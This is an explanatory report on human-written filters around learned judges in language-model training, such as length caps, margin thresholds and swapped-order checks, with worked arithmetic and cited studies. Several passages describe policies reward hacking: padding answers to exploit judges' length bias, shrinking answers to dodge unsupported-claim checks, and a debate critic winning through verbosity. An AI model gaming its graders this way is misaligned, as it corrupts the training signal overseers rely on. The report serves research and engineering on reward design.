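# Hand-Coded Filters Around Learned Judges in AI Training: What They Correct, What They Hide and What They Say About Designers' Trust

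## How learned judges are used in training, and where rules are placed around them

Pre-training adjusts a large language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions, so developers add a second stage, post-training, in which they show the model good answers or reward it for producing them. This requires telling good answers from bad ones many thousands of times. A computer can often do this in mathematics and programming, by comparing the answer with a known solution or running the code. No such check exists for an essay or a piece of advice, and paying people to read every answer costs too much, so developers use another model for much of the grading.

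A *learned judge* is a trained model whose score or verdict decides which outputs developers keep, prefer or reward. A *filter* is any explicit human-written rule that removes, reweights or overrides what a learned judge has scored or will score. Examples include a cap on length, a list of banned phrases, a minimum gap between two scores and a check for duplicates. Filters are short and readable, whereas a judge's mistakes are hidden in billions of parameters, so filters can offer clues to those mistakes. A rule against long answers may exist because the judge overrates them, but it may also exist to save computing time or to correct errors by human labellers. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the judge does and at which point the rule applies.

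### Reward models and LLM judges

A *reward model* scores an answer with a single number. According to Lambert's post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually build one by attaching a small layer to a language model. The layer turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into the score. Developers then train the model on *preference pairs*, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

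The link between scores and choices comes from the statistics of paired comparisons and carries the name Bradley-Terry. It supposes that every answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score r gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

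Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the pairs, which pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones.

This formula uses only the difference between the scores, called the *margin*. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the result, so a raw score of 4 means little on its own, and a rule like "keep everything above 4" needs to be calibrated against something else. The training loss also ignores how strongly the annotator preferred the winning answer, so it treats a pair the annotator found nearly tied the same as a pair with an obvious winner.

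An *LLM judge* is a general language model that developers prompt to score or compare answers. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models. The prompt asks for a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or tie. It includes the instruction "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation," but nothing checks whether the judge follows it. A filter runs in ordinary code outside the judge, so it applies whether or not the judge follows its instructions.

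LLM judges often work from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that the judge checks one by one. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum, Σ w_k · s_k, where s_k is the score on criterion k and w_k its weight. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave each question its own list of required and optional points. The required points carry 80% of the score, and optional points count only once an answer has covered all the required ones, so an answer with three of four required points gets 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6. Rubrics are attractive because anyone can see which criterion earned the marks. However, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), they depend strongly on the quality of the model that checks the criteria.

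Both sorts of judge can learn biases from their labels. Lambert lists several that are common in preference data: the opening of an answer influences the choice too much, flattery is preferred to accuracy, and longer or more heavily formatted answers are rated too highly. Lambert adds that length and formatting biases are easier to detect and correct than flattery. This probably explains much about which filters exist, since a simple rule can count words but cannot recognise flattery. So the number of length rules is weak evidence that length is the judges' worst problem. A more direct measure is the *false-positive rate*, the share of bad outputs of a given kind that the judge accepts as good. It can be low on average and still very high for one kind of bad output.

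### What the judge decides

The simplest use of a learned judge is to select training examples. Developers sample many answers to a prompt, have the judge score them, keep the best and train the model to imitate those. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes several variants of this method. If the judge makes a mistake, a bad example enters a fixed collection, where people can still find it before training starts.

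Judges also rank answers to make preference pairs. These pairs can train a model directly through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, or they can train a reward model, which is itself a learned judge. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a reward model this way for the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It prompted an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to label 66,000 pairs and fitted the reward model to the labels, so any bias in DeepSeek-V3's judgements could pass into the reward model. The contrast between the two answers in a pair matters as much as the quality of the better one. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model, the developers first tried using better models to write the answers, but this gave no improvement over their older data. Results improved when they widened the gap between chosen and rejected answers.

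The third job is rewarding a model during reinforcement learning. The model in training, the *policy*, writes answers, the judge scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *group-relative training* (GRPO, for group relative policy optimisation) the policy writes a group of G answers to each prompt, sixteen in the case of DeepSeek-R1, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward r_i with the rest of its group:

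advantage_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G).

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Four answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 give the same advantages, so dividing by std can magnify differences that are only noise in the judge's scores. Dr. GRPO, one of the variants that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares, drops the division and uses the score minus the group mean.

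A judge's error does more damage in reinforcement learning than in a fixed data set, because the policy keeps producing new answers and every update moves it towards whatever scored well. *Reward hacking* means raising the judge's score without improving what the score was meant to measure, or while making it worse. Wang and colleagues saw a clear case when they rewarded a model only if an LLM judge found no unsupported sentence in its answer. Within a few training steps the answers became much shorter, since an answer with fewer claims is less likely to include an unsupported one.

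The judge in that example may have made no mistakes. The remaining sentences may well have been supported, but the reward gave no credit for what was missing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction between a judge that credits criteria wrongly and a rubric that leaves something out. Designers can add a filter in response to either fault, but only the judge's own errors are a reason to distrust the judge.

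### Four places for a filter

A filter can run before the judge does. After seeing answers shrink, Wang and colleagues gave a fixed penalty to any answer too short to assess, without calling the judge. This saves a call and blocks the most extreme shortening, but it leaves no record of how the judge would have scored the blocked answers. The rule did not remove the incentive to shorten answers. With it in place, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same reward still went from 19.4 factual claims per answer before training to 8.6 after.

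Other filters act on the judge's score. A *penalty* subtracts from the score when an answer triggers the rule, while a *gate* replaces or limits the score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric judges in reinforcement learning, uses a typical penalty. Answers can be up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, but the penalty rises linearly from 0 at 4,096 tokens to 0.5 at the limit, so an answer of 6,144 tokens loses 0.25. The researchers left the penalty out of the validation scores, which keeps the judge's unadjusted scores visible.

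Under group-relative training, a penalty on one answer also changes the advantages of the others in its group. Suppose the best of the four answers above, which scored 0.8, runs too long and loses 0.5. The scores are now 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, and the advantages become −1.18, 0.17, 1.52 and −0.51. Training now discourages the formerly best answer and mildly encourages the one with 0.4, which it had discouraged before, though that answer is unchanged. If all four answers had run too long and lost the same amount, the mean would have dropped by that amount too, so every advantage would have stayed the same and the penalty would have had no effect on training.

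Some rules at this point address problems other than faults in the judge. DeepSeek's researchers found that their model mixed languages in its reasoning, so they added a reward term equal to the share of words in the target language. The term slightly lowered performance in a test, but they kept it because it made the reasoning easier for people to read. They also applied it to mathematics and code, where a fixed program, not a learned judge, graded the answers, so distrust of a judge cannot explain the rule.

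A filter can also act on a comparison between two answers. When DeepSeek-V3 labelled pairs for the reward model, the researchers queried it four times per pair, randomly varying which answer appeared as A and which as B. They averaged the four judgments and kept the pair only if the score difference exceeded 1. Random placement counters the known effect of an answer's position on the verdict. The threshold discards pairs with close average scores, whatever the reason they are close.

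The remaining filters act on data that the judge has already selected. They can catch patterns that no single example shows. DeepSeek's researchers made sure that chosen and rejected answers had comparable lengths across the whole data set, a rule that one long chosen answer does not break by itself. Limits on repeated phrases and the removal of duplicates work in the same way.

A filter's *hit rate* is the share of outputs that trigger it. It does not measure whether the filter helps. Testing that requires an *independent check*, meaning a measure of quality that neither the judge nor the filter helped to produce, such as fresh human ratings or a test with known answers. DeepSeek had such a check in CodeForces programming contests, where its model's results fell while the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the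 1,700 steps of the final training stage.

### A documented pipeline: Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's July 2024 report on its language models, documents an entire system of judges and filters. The report is now dated, but it describes nearly every kind of rule being used around two judges at once.

Meta's team ran post-training in six rounds. In each, annotators compared two answers from different models and rated the one they preferred as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. For some prompts they also edited the preferred answer, which gave a ranking of three answers. The team trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to pick the best of typically 10 to 30 sampled answers to each prompt. They then fine-tuned the language model on the selected answers and synthetic data, and finished the round with DPO.

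The earliest filter applies to the comparisons. For both the reward model and DPO, the Llama 3 team kept only pairs labeled "better" or "significantly better" and discarded closer calls. This resembles DeepSeek's score threshold, but the labels came from people. When two answers are very similar, a person's choice between them can be close to random, and the filter removes that human noise before it reaches the reward model. The filter is therefore evidence about the annotators as well as the judge. The training loss provides another reason for it. Llama 2's loss included a margin term based on the strength of each preference, but the team dropped that term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains from it as the data grew. Without it, every remaining pair counts equally, so strength of preference affects training mainly through the filter.

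For languages other than English, a check before the reward model made sure the answer matched the prompt's language and script. For example, a Hindi question typed in Roman letters should not get a reply in Devanagari.

The team next wrote rules for the collected data, most of which other models had generated. In early rounds it had noticed too many emojis and exclamation points and an over-apologetic tone, so it used rules to remove or modify such examples. For phrases like "I'm sorry" and "I apologize", it balanced how often they occurred in the data instead of banning them. An occasional apology is fine, but an apology in every third answer is tiresome. A judge that scores answers one at a time cannot detect this repetition, however good it is, so the rule handles a problem that the judge could not.

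Meta's team scored quality with two judges, a reward model and a prompted version of Llama 3. An example passed the reward model if its score fell in the top quarter, a relative cutoff that works even though Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. Llama 3 rated general English examples on a three-point scale for accuracy, instruction following and tone, and coding examples on a two-point scale for bugs and user intention. Only the maximum score counted as high quality. The two judges often disagreed. The team kept an example if either judge marked it high quality, because combining the signals gave the best recall (the share of truly good examples found) on an internal test set.

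Meta's rule accepts an example when either judge approves it, rather than requiring both. Suppose each judge recognises 60% of the good examples and wrongly passes 10% of the bad ones, and that their errors are independent. Accepting an example when either approves would find 84% of the good ones and let in 19% of the bad, while requiring both would find 36% and let in 1%. A team that mainly feared letting in bad examples would have required both. Meta's rule fits a concern that each judge alone rejected too much good material. The judges' disagreement proves that at least one of them was often wrong by the team's own standard of quality, but it doesn't show which one. Comparing their recall doesn't settle this either, because recall ignores the bad examples let in.

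The team applied a stricter rule to coding data. Earlier versions of Llama 3 gave each sample one point for correctness and one for style, and the team kept only samples that earned both. Benchmark performance fell, mainly because the rule removed a disproportionate number of hard prompts. The team then revised answers to some of the hardest problems until they met the judge's criteria, which kept those prompts in the data without changing the judge's standard. A last pass removed near-duplicates.

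Meta's team preferred DPO to more complex reinforcement learning, which it considered less stable and harder to scale. Since then, practice has moved towards rubric judges that score the policy's answers during reinforcement learning. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trained the later Llama 4 Maverick against a judge fine-tuned to check rubrics. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) dropped single-score reward models and used the policy as its own judge, guided by rubrics.

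## Length caps and length penalties

Many learned judges give a longer answer a higher score than a shorter one of equal quality. Researchers call this length bias or verbosity bias. A policy in training can exploit it by padding its answers, which is easier than improving them.

### How much judges favour length

The early evidence comes from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models, small and old by present standards, with reward models built from three data sets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (dialogues). Answers grew longer on all three, and the average on WebGPT rose from 100 tokens to 230. To measure how much of the reward gain came from length alone, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin, where length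 could explain almost none of the gain. Gains within bins made up 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers had started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula, 1 − |length/L − 1|, that rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length L. On WebGPT, the model trained this way beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained with the learned reward. On RLCD, the length-only reward did slightly better than the learned one, 64% to 63%. Language models judged these comparisons and may also have favoured longer answers, so the similar results don't prove that the reward models had learned nothing beyond length. The bin analysis is stronger evidence because it doesn't rely on a second judge.

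More recent judges differ in whether they favour longer answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five LLM judges 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added only elaboration, no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter answers at −0.12. Claude's lean is much less certain than Llama's because it rests on a net difference of six pairs, compared with 22 for Llama. All five models have newer successors, so the spread between judges is more informative than any one figure.

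Whether Claude's preference counts as a bias is also debatable, because the longer answers were mostly filler and a careful human reader might prefer the shorter ones too. As a control, Soumik included 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases, with Claude at 96%. So a judge that favoured answers without padding could still recognise missing content, which a rule that only counts words cannot do.

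The basic difficulty with length rules is that better answers often contain more and so need more words. A correlation between length and score therefore doesn't show that the judge is wrong. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, propose a more precise test. They take a pair of answers that a reward model has ranked, rewrite the answers several times at different lengths with the same meaning, and have the reward model rank them again. If the ranking flips in more than half of the comparisons, they flag the pair as length-biased. The test depends on the rewrites keeping the original meaning, so an automatic classifier checks that they do. Kim and colleagues then use the flagged pairs to retrain the reward model, which corrects the judge itself instead of working around its bias with a filter.

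### Hard caps and gradual penalties

The simplest length rule is a hard cap. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives any response over the maximum length a reward of −1, on the view that running over is a worse failure than answering incorrectly. A cap like this is abrupt. One extra token can turn a good answer into the worst in its group, while below the limit the cap puts no pressure on length at all. A policy trained with a judge that likes long answers can pad right up to the line. (The method in that work adds a separate penalty that does act below the cap.)

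A gradual penalty uses two limits: a soft cap, where the penalty starts, and a hard cap, where it reaches its maximum. Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation*, used one at the software company Intuit. Their policy reads a business's accounts and recommends an action. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.5, checks the recommendation against ten yes-or-no quality criteria, such as whether it cites a concrete number and whether it acknowledges the main risk. For any recommendation that passes a separate safety check, the reward is

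R = c − p,

where c is the share of the ten criteria that the recommendation meets and p is a length penalty between 0 and 0.2. The penalty applies to the model's reasoning. It is zero up to the soft cap and rises in a straight line to 0.2 at the hard cap.

If the caps are 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, for example, the penalty between them is p = 0.2 × (length − 1,000) / 1,000, so using 1,500 tokens of reasoning reduces the score by 0.1. Each satisfied criterion adds 0.1, so a recommendation that meets eight criteria after 1,500 tokens gets 0.7, the same as one that meets seven after 900.

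If both answers stay under 1,500 tokens, the penalty is always smaller than one criterion, so it can break ties but can't reverse the judge's order. At 2,000 tokens it cancels two criteria. How far a length penalty overrules a judge therefore depends on its size relative to the steps in the judge's score. A maximum penalty of 0.2 could not outweigh even one criterion if the rubric had only four, worth 0.25 each.

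Using a length penalty to separate tied answers can have a large effect under group-relative training. Suppose four answers to one prompt all meet eight criteria, with reasoning of 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300 tokens. Their rewards are 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, these small gaps become advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. For that prompt, the policy learns only to be brief. Such ties become more likely as the policy improves. The Intuit model's average on the rubric rose from 8.5 criteria out of 10 before training to 9.5 after, which leaves little room for the judge's scores to differ.

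The penalty also stops growing at the hard cap. If the policy can keep writing past it, a 2,000-token answer and a 5,000-token answer both lose 0.2. Equal deductions cancel out within a group, so the penalty has no effect once every answer is over the hard cap. A gradual penalty works best if it is introduced while most answers are still under the cap.

### Choosing the shorter of two good answers

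Developers who build preference pairs can account for length without subtracting a penalty from the score. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from Meta and two American universities, describes a model that judges its own answers and trains on the resulting pairs. For each prompt, it writes seven answers and scores each one by averaging eleven judgments on a five-point scale. The usual method takes the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest as rejected. Because the judge tended to score longer answers higher, that method made answers longer with every round of training.

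The researchers instead treat answers with nearly equal scores as equally good. A parameter ρ between 0 and 1 sets how close the scores must be. If S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, the top tier runs from (1 − ρ)S_max + ρS_min to S_max, and the *shortest* answer in it becomes the chosen one. The bottom tier runs from S_min to (1 − ρ)S_min + ρS_max, and the *longest* answer in it becomes the rejected one. With scores from 2.5 to 4.5 and ρ = 0.2, the top tier starts at 4.1 and the bottom tier ends at 2.9.

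At ρ = 0 the judge's scores alone determine the result, while at ρ = 1 both tiers cover the whole range, so the shortest answer always wins and the longest always loses, regardless of the judge's scores. Choosing ρ therefore means deciding how large a difference in the judge's scores must be to count.

Over four rounds with this rule, average answer length on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose by only about 5%, while the model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Much of that gain has other causes, including extra training of the model as a judge. A version with the same length rule but without that training reached 35.5%. The length rule kept answers from growing much while the model improved.

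### Correcting the score afterwards

AlpacaEval's length adjustment is a rule applied after a judge. In the benchmark, an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Since 2024, AlpacaEval's maintainers have published a length-controlled win rate beside the raw one. A regression estimates how much differences in length explain the judge's verdicts, and the corrected figure is the predicted win rate with that difference set to zero. After the third round of Meta-Rewarding, the model's raw win rate was 37.2% and its corrected rate was 35.5%. After the fourth, when its answers were 3% shorter, the two rates were almost identical. Publishing both rates lets readers see how much the correction changed the result.

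The equivalent in training is to estimate how many points a reward model gives for length and subtract them. This requires some assumption about how score varies with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) says that earlier methods mostly assumed a straight line or left the shape unspecified, and instead trains a small extra model to fit a curve. If the points given for length level off after a few hundred words, a straight line will subtract too much from very long answers. But where long answers score well because they are complete, even a better curve will remove credit they deserve, because the correction uses only length and score.

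### Word limits in debate

Length bias is a greater problem when one model is rewarded for persuading the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind to play both a generator, which solves a mathematics problem, and a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker LLM judge decides who is right. The critic's reward is 1 minus the generator's, so the critic benefits from winning whether or not the solution is correct.

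In preliminary experiments without word limits, the critic's messages grew much longer and it won on almost every prompt, which the researchers attributed to the judge's verbosity bias. They then limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, stating the limit in the prompt and applying a penalty proportional to the excess. The generator's solution had no word limit. With these limits, debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7% on held-out problems, against 72.6% for training with the judge alone, and its accuracy held up longer as training continued. The problems had known answers, which provided an independent check on these results. The results support debate with limits but do not isolate the limits' contribution. The evidence for the limits themselves is the researchers' account of the early runs, which gives no figures.

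Results were similar at all three limits, so the exact number seems to matter little within this range. At 150 words, though, the critic became more aggressive, using bold text and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues also note that a critic with so few words may be unable to explain a subtle error clearly, even when a longer explanation would have helped the judge. Limiting the generator worked less well. When they made it write numbered steps, each with a character limit, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in ordinary training. They suspect that following the format left the generator less capacity for the mathematics.

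### Instructions to the judge and matched lengths

Another option is to tell the judge how to treat length. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe a family of openly documented Japanese models that can reason at low, medium or high effort. To build preference pairs, they sampled four answers to each prompt and had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b score them from 1 to 10. The judge's prompt contains the line "Do NOT penalize brevity itself." This refers to the reasoning, which is deliberately short at low effort, and is not a general request to favour short answers. The prompt also includes an instruction to lower the rating for repetition and filler.

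But the prompt lists depth and specificity among its criteria, and a longer answer can meet both more easily. At an earlier stage of the same project, an example entered the training data only if the judge gave it full marks on five dimensions, including "Detail". Some of a judge's apparent length bias may be a preference its designers requested.

In addition to using the instruction, Liu and colleagues countered length bias by dropping every pair in which the token lengths of the chosen and rejected answers differed by a factor of more than 1.5. Unlike a penalty, this rule doesn't require developers to know whether the judge favors longer or shorter answers. But if the chosen answer is consistently 1.3 times as long as the rejected one, every pair passes and the policy can still learn that longer is better. DeepSeek's approach of comparing lengths across the whole data set would catch that.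 The rule also discards pairs in which the longer answer won because it contained something the other lacked.

Comparing reports of similar length can also show how well a judge does without length as a clue. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), Liu, Zhong and colleagues collected long research reports and grouped only those within 10% of each other in length, after deleting web addresses that would have inflated the counts. The best single-score reward model picked the better report in 68% of pairs, while GPT-4.1 as an LLM judge did so in 92%.

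### Caps for memory, cost and runaway reasoning

Some length rules have nothing to do with a judge's preferences. The clearest example is in *DAPO* (2025), a system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that trains a model on mathematics without a learned judge. A fixed program compares each final answer with the known one and gives +1 if they match and −1 if they don't.

DAPO still has a length penalty, because generation has to stop somewhere. It cuts answers off at 20,480 tokens. By default, a truncated answer receives a bad reward even if its reasoning was sound up to that point, which wrongly teaches the model that the reasoning was bad. The researchers first left truncated answers out of the training update. With that change, the model scored 36 on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, compared with 30 for the plain method. They later added a gradual penalty, which is zero up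 to 16,384 tokens and then falls linearly to −1 at 20,480. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With this penalty, the score rose from 38 to 41. The researchers added their techniques one after another, so the three-point gain measures the penalty's effect on top of the earlier changes and might differ in another order.

The financial-advice penalty also belongs here, although that system has a learned judge. Ben Shoham and colleagues report that in early runs the reasoning kept growing until the model no longer produced valid JSON, the structured format required for the recommendation. The penalty counts reasoning tokens, while the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scores the recommendation, and nothing in their account suggests that it was rewarding long-windedness.

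LLM-jp-4 uses both kinds of rule. The 1.5 ratio is meant to counter length bias. A separate rule drops any preference pair with a sequence over about 64,000 tokens, because the model can't process more than that at once. You can't tell a rule's purpose from its shape, since DAPO's penalty rises linearly, just like the one *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses with a rubric judge. It is more useful to look at what text the rule measures, whether a learned judge scores that text, and what reason the developers give.

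### Where length rules break

Length rules most often fail by removing useful content along with the padding. Singhal and colleagues balanced a reward model's training pairs so that longer answers were not preferred more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, this cut the correlation between length and score from 0.72 to −0.13, but the model's accuracy in predicting which answer people had preferred fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Some of this loss may not be real, because the test labels also leaned slightly towards longer answers. Still, the reward model seems to have learned little about quality apart from length. On RLCD, balancing lowered accuracy from 80% to 73% and reduced the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62.

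Rules applied during reinforcement learning did little better in their experiments. One version added (1 − length/N) × σ to each reward, where N is a maximum length and σ here is the recent standard deviation of rewards. On WebGPT and Stack, training with this term failed to raise the reward. On RLCD it shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the resulting model won only 44% of comparisons with the one trained without a penalty. Leaving long answers out of training failed on Stack and RLCD. On WebGPT it reduced the average length from 230 tokens to 127, and the model won 48% of comparisons. The comparisons were judged by LLMs that may favour length, so the win rates probably understate how good the shorter answers were. That bias does less to explain the failures to train. If a reward model mostly rewards length, a length penalty leaves the policy with little to learn from.

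A fixed penalty also assumes that the judge scores longer answers higher, and by about the expected amount. Suppose one judge adds 0.08 to an answer's score for padding. A penalty of 0.1 roughly cancels this. If the team then switches to a judge that already takes off 0.03 for the same padding and keeps the penalty, the padded answer loses 0.13 in total, and the scoring is now biased against length. Even if the extra text includes a point that satisfies one more criterion, worth 0.1, the longer answer scores 0.03 below the shorter one.

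This worry is realistic because Soumik's results differ in sign between judges. The results can't be used directly to set a penalty, since they are counts of verdicts, not points on a reward scale. A team would have to measure its own judge on padded and complete answers, and again whenever it changed the judge. Soumik also tried several changes to how the judges were used, including detailed rubrics, step-by-step reasoning and swapping the order of the answers, but none reduced length bias in every judge.

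Questions differ as well. A limit that suits a simple request may be far too tight for a difficult proof. One remedy, which *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets out and tests, is to compare each answer with correct answers to the same question. A wrong answer gets 0, and a correct one gets

1 − α × σ((length − mean) / std).

The mean and standard deviation are those of the correct answers to that question, σ is the logistic function again, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length gets 0.80, one that is a standard deviation longer gets 0.71, and one that is a standard deviation shorter gets 0.89. Long reasoning loses little reward on a question where every correct answer is long, and as long as α is below 1, every correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. The method depends on knowing which answers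 are correct. If a learned judge replaced the answer key, the mean and standard deviation would come from the answers it marked correct, and if those were padded, the mean length would rise and padding would be penalized less.

The strength of a length penalty needs tuning even when the problems have known answers. *MetaCtrl* (2026) trains a separate controller to manage how long a reasoning model thinks. With a weight of 0.5 on efficiency, output became 42.5% to 64.5% shorter and accuracy improved on all five benchmarks. Doubling the weight to 1.0 shortened the output further but lowered accuracy. The researchers could detect the drop because they could check the answers. For an essay or advice, a judge biased toward brevity could score the over-shortened answers just as highly.

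## Margin thresholds, ties and swapped-order checks

To write a length rule, developers need to know in advance that their judge overrates length. Other rules don't require knowledge of a specific bias. They discard or weaken a verdict when there are signs that it is unreliable, such as two nearly equal scores or a verdict that changes when the order of the answers is swapped.

### Close scores and reversed verdicts

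Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, tested whether close scores mark doubtful pairs. They took 512 preference pairs with human labels, scored them with a reward model and sorted them by margin into five equal groups. GPT-4 then compared each pair 12 times. In the group with the largest margins, it gave the same verdict all 12 times for more than half of the pairs and agreed with the human label 83% of the time. In the group with the smallest margins, it gave the same verdict all 12 times for fewer than 40% of the pairs, split between 6–6 and 9–3 on nearly 40%, and agreed with the human label less than 50% of the time.

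How often a judge's verdict flips also depends on the type of question. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's verdicts flipped at most 4% of the time on three knowledge questions but between 28% and 46% on three coding questions.

Order effects can be just as large. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. They kept the summaries similar in length, showed every pair in both orders and made the judge pick a winner. Swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. A judge picking at random would reverse itself 50% of the time. But in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary placed next to the article. When the researchers moved the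 article from after the summaries to before them, DeepSeek-V3.1 went from favouring the second summary to strongly favouring the first.

This problem has mostly disappeared in the strongest current judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly ever changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text, and all eight changed verdicts after a swap. These models cost 37 times less than the 2026 LLM judges, which makes them attractive for labelling large data sets, so order checks are still useful.

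The result of a swapped-order check also depends on how developers read the verdict. One method that takes little compute uses the probabilities of the judge's first output token, without letting the judge write anything. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs on which a judge did not commit to an answer. Swapping the order flipped 89.7% of the verdicts read from the first token, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its answer first. Accuracy barely differed between the two methods in most conditions. A rule that drops reversed pairs could therefore discard almost twice as many of these pairs when developers read the first token.

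### What a margin means

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the higher-scoring answer has a 55% chance of being the preferred one at a margin of 0.2, 73% at a margin of 1 and 88% at a margin of 2. If these probabilities are accurate, about 45 in 100 labels are wrong at a margin of 0.2 and about 12 in 100 at a margin of 2. A team that wants at least 90% confidence in every label needs a threshold of about 2.2.

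Lin and colleagues give a mathematical reason to drop close pairs. Suppose a pair has a margin of m, and a share p of all annotators would prefer the chosen answer. The training loss averaged over many annotators would be

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m),

but most data sets have one label per pair, so training uses only −log σ(m). The difference between the two is (1 − p) × m. At a margin of 1, that is 0.45 for a pair on which annotators split 55 to 45, and only 0.05 for one on which they split 95 to 5. More labels would shrink the error, but for pairs with p between 0.3 and 0.7, Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating p to within 10 points takes 28 to 97 annotations each. Dropping the pair is much cheaper.

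The percentages apply only to scores on the Bradley-Terry scale. If an LLM judge grades answers from 0 to 1, a margin of 0.2 is a fifth of the whole scale and doesn't necessarily correspond to a 55% probability that the higher-scored answer is preferred.

### Margins, bars, ties and clamps

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, use a margin rule on a scale from 0 to 1. Their model takes the internal activations of a language model and tries to reconstruct the text that produced them. It writes eight reconstructions for each input. An LLM judge grades how well each one supports answers about the text's gist and details, and a program measures how many names and numbers match. The reward R is a weighted average of these scores. The best candidate becomes the chosen answer and the worst the rejected one, and the pair stays in the data only if

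R(chosen) − R(rejected) > 0.2.

The judge's grades come in steps of 0.25. In one tested weighting, gist and detail each count for 35%, so one step in either grade is worth 0.0875. If two candidates match equally well on names and numbers, their gist and detail grades must differ by at least three steps in total to pass the margin threshold.

A combined margin can hide a weakness in one component, so Zhao and colleagues also require the chosen answer to match names and numbers at least as well as the rejected one. They don't require this for the detail score. In the pairs built from Wikipedia texts, the chosen answer had the higher detail score in only 61.8%, and both answers scored zero in 22.6%.

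Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) instead set an absolute threshold in CuratorKIT, an open-source library for preparing training data. An LLM judge scores each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness and averages the scores. The chosen answer must reach the threshold, 0.7 in their example, and the rejected answer must fall below it.

The two rules remove different pairs. Scores of 0.95 and 0.72 pass a 0.2 margin but fail the bar, because both answers are good. Scores of 0.60 and 0.30 also pass the margin but fail the bar, because the better answer isn't good enough to imitate. Scores of 0.71 and 0.69 pass the bar, although a gap of 0.02 may be noise. A team worried about both weak chosen answers and near-ties needs both rules. CuratorKIT records the reason for every rejection, so developers can later check whether the judge was right about the rejected pairs.

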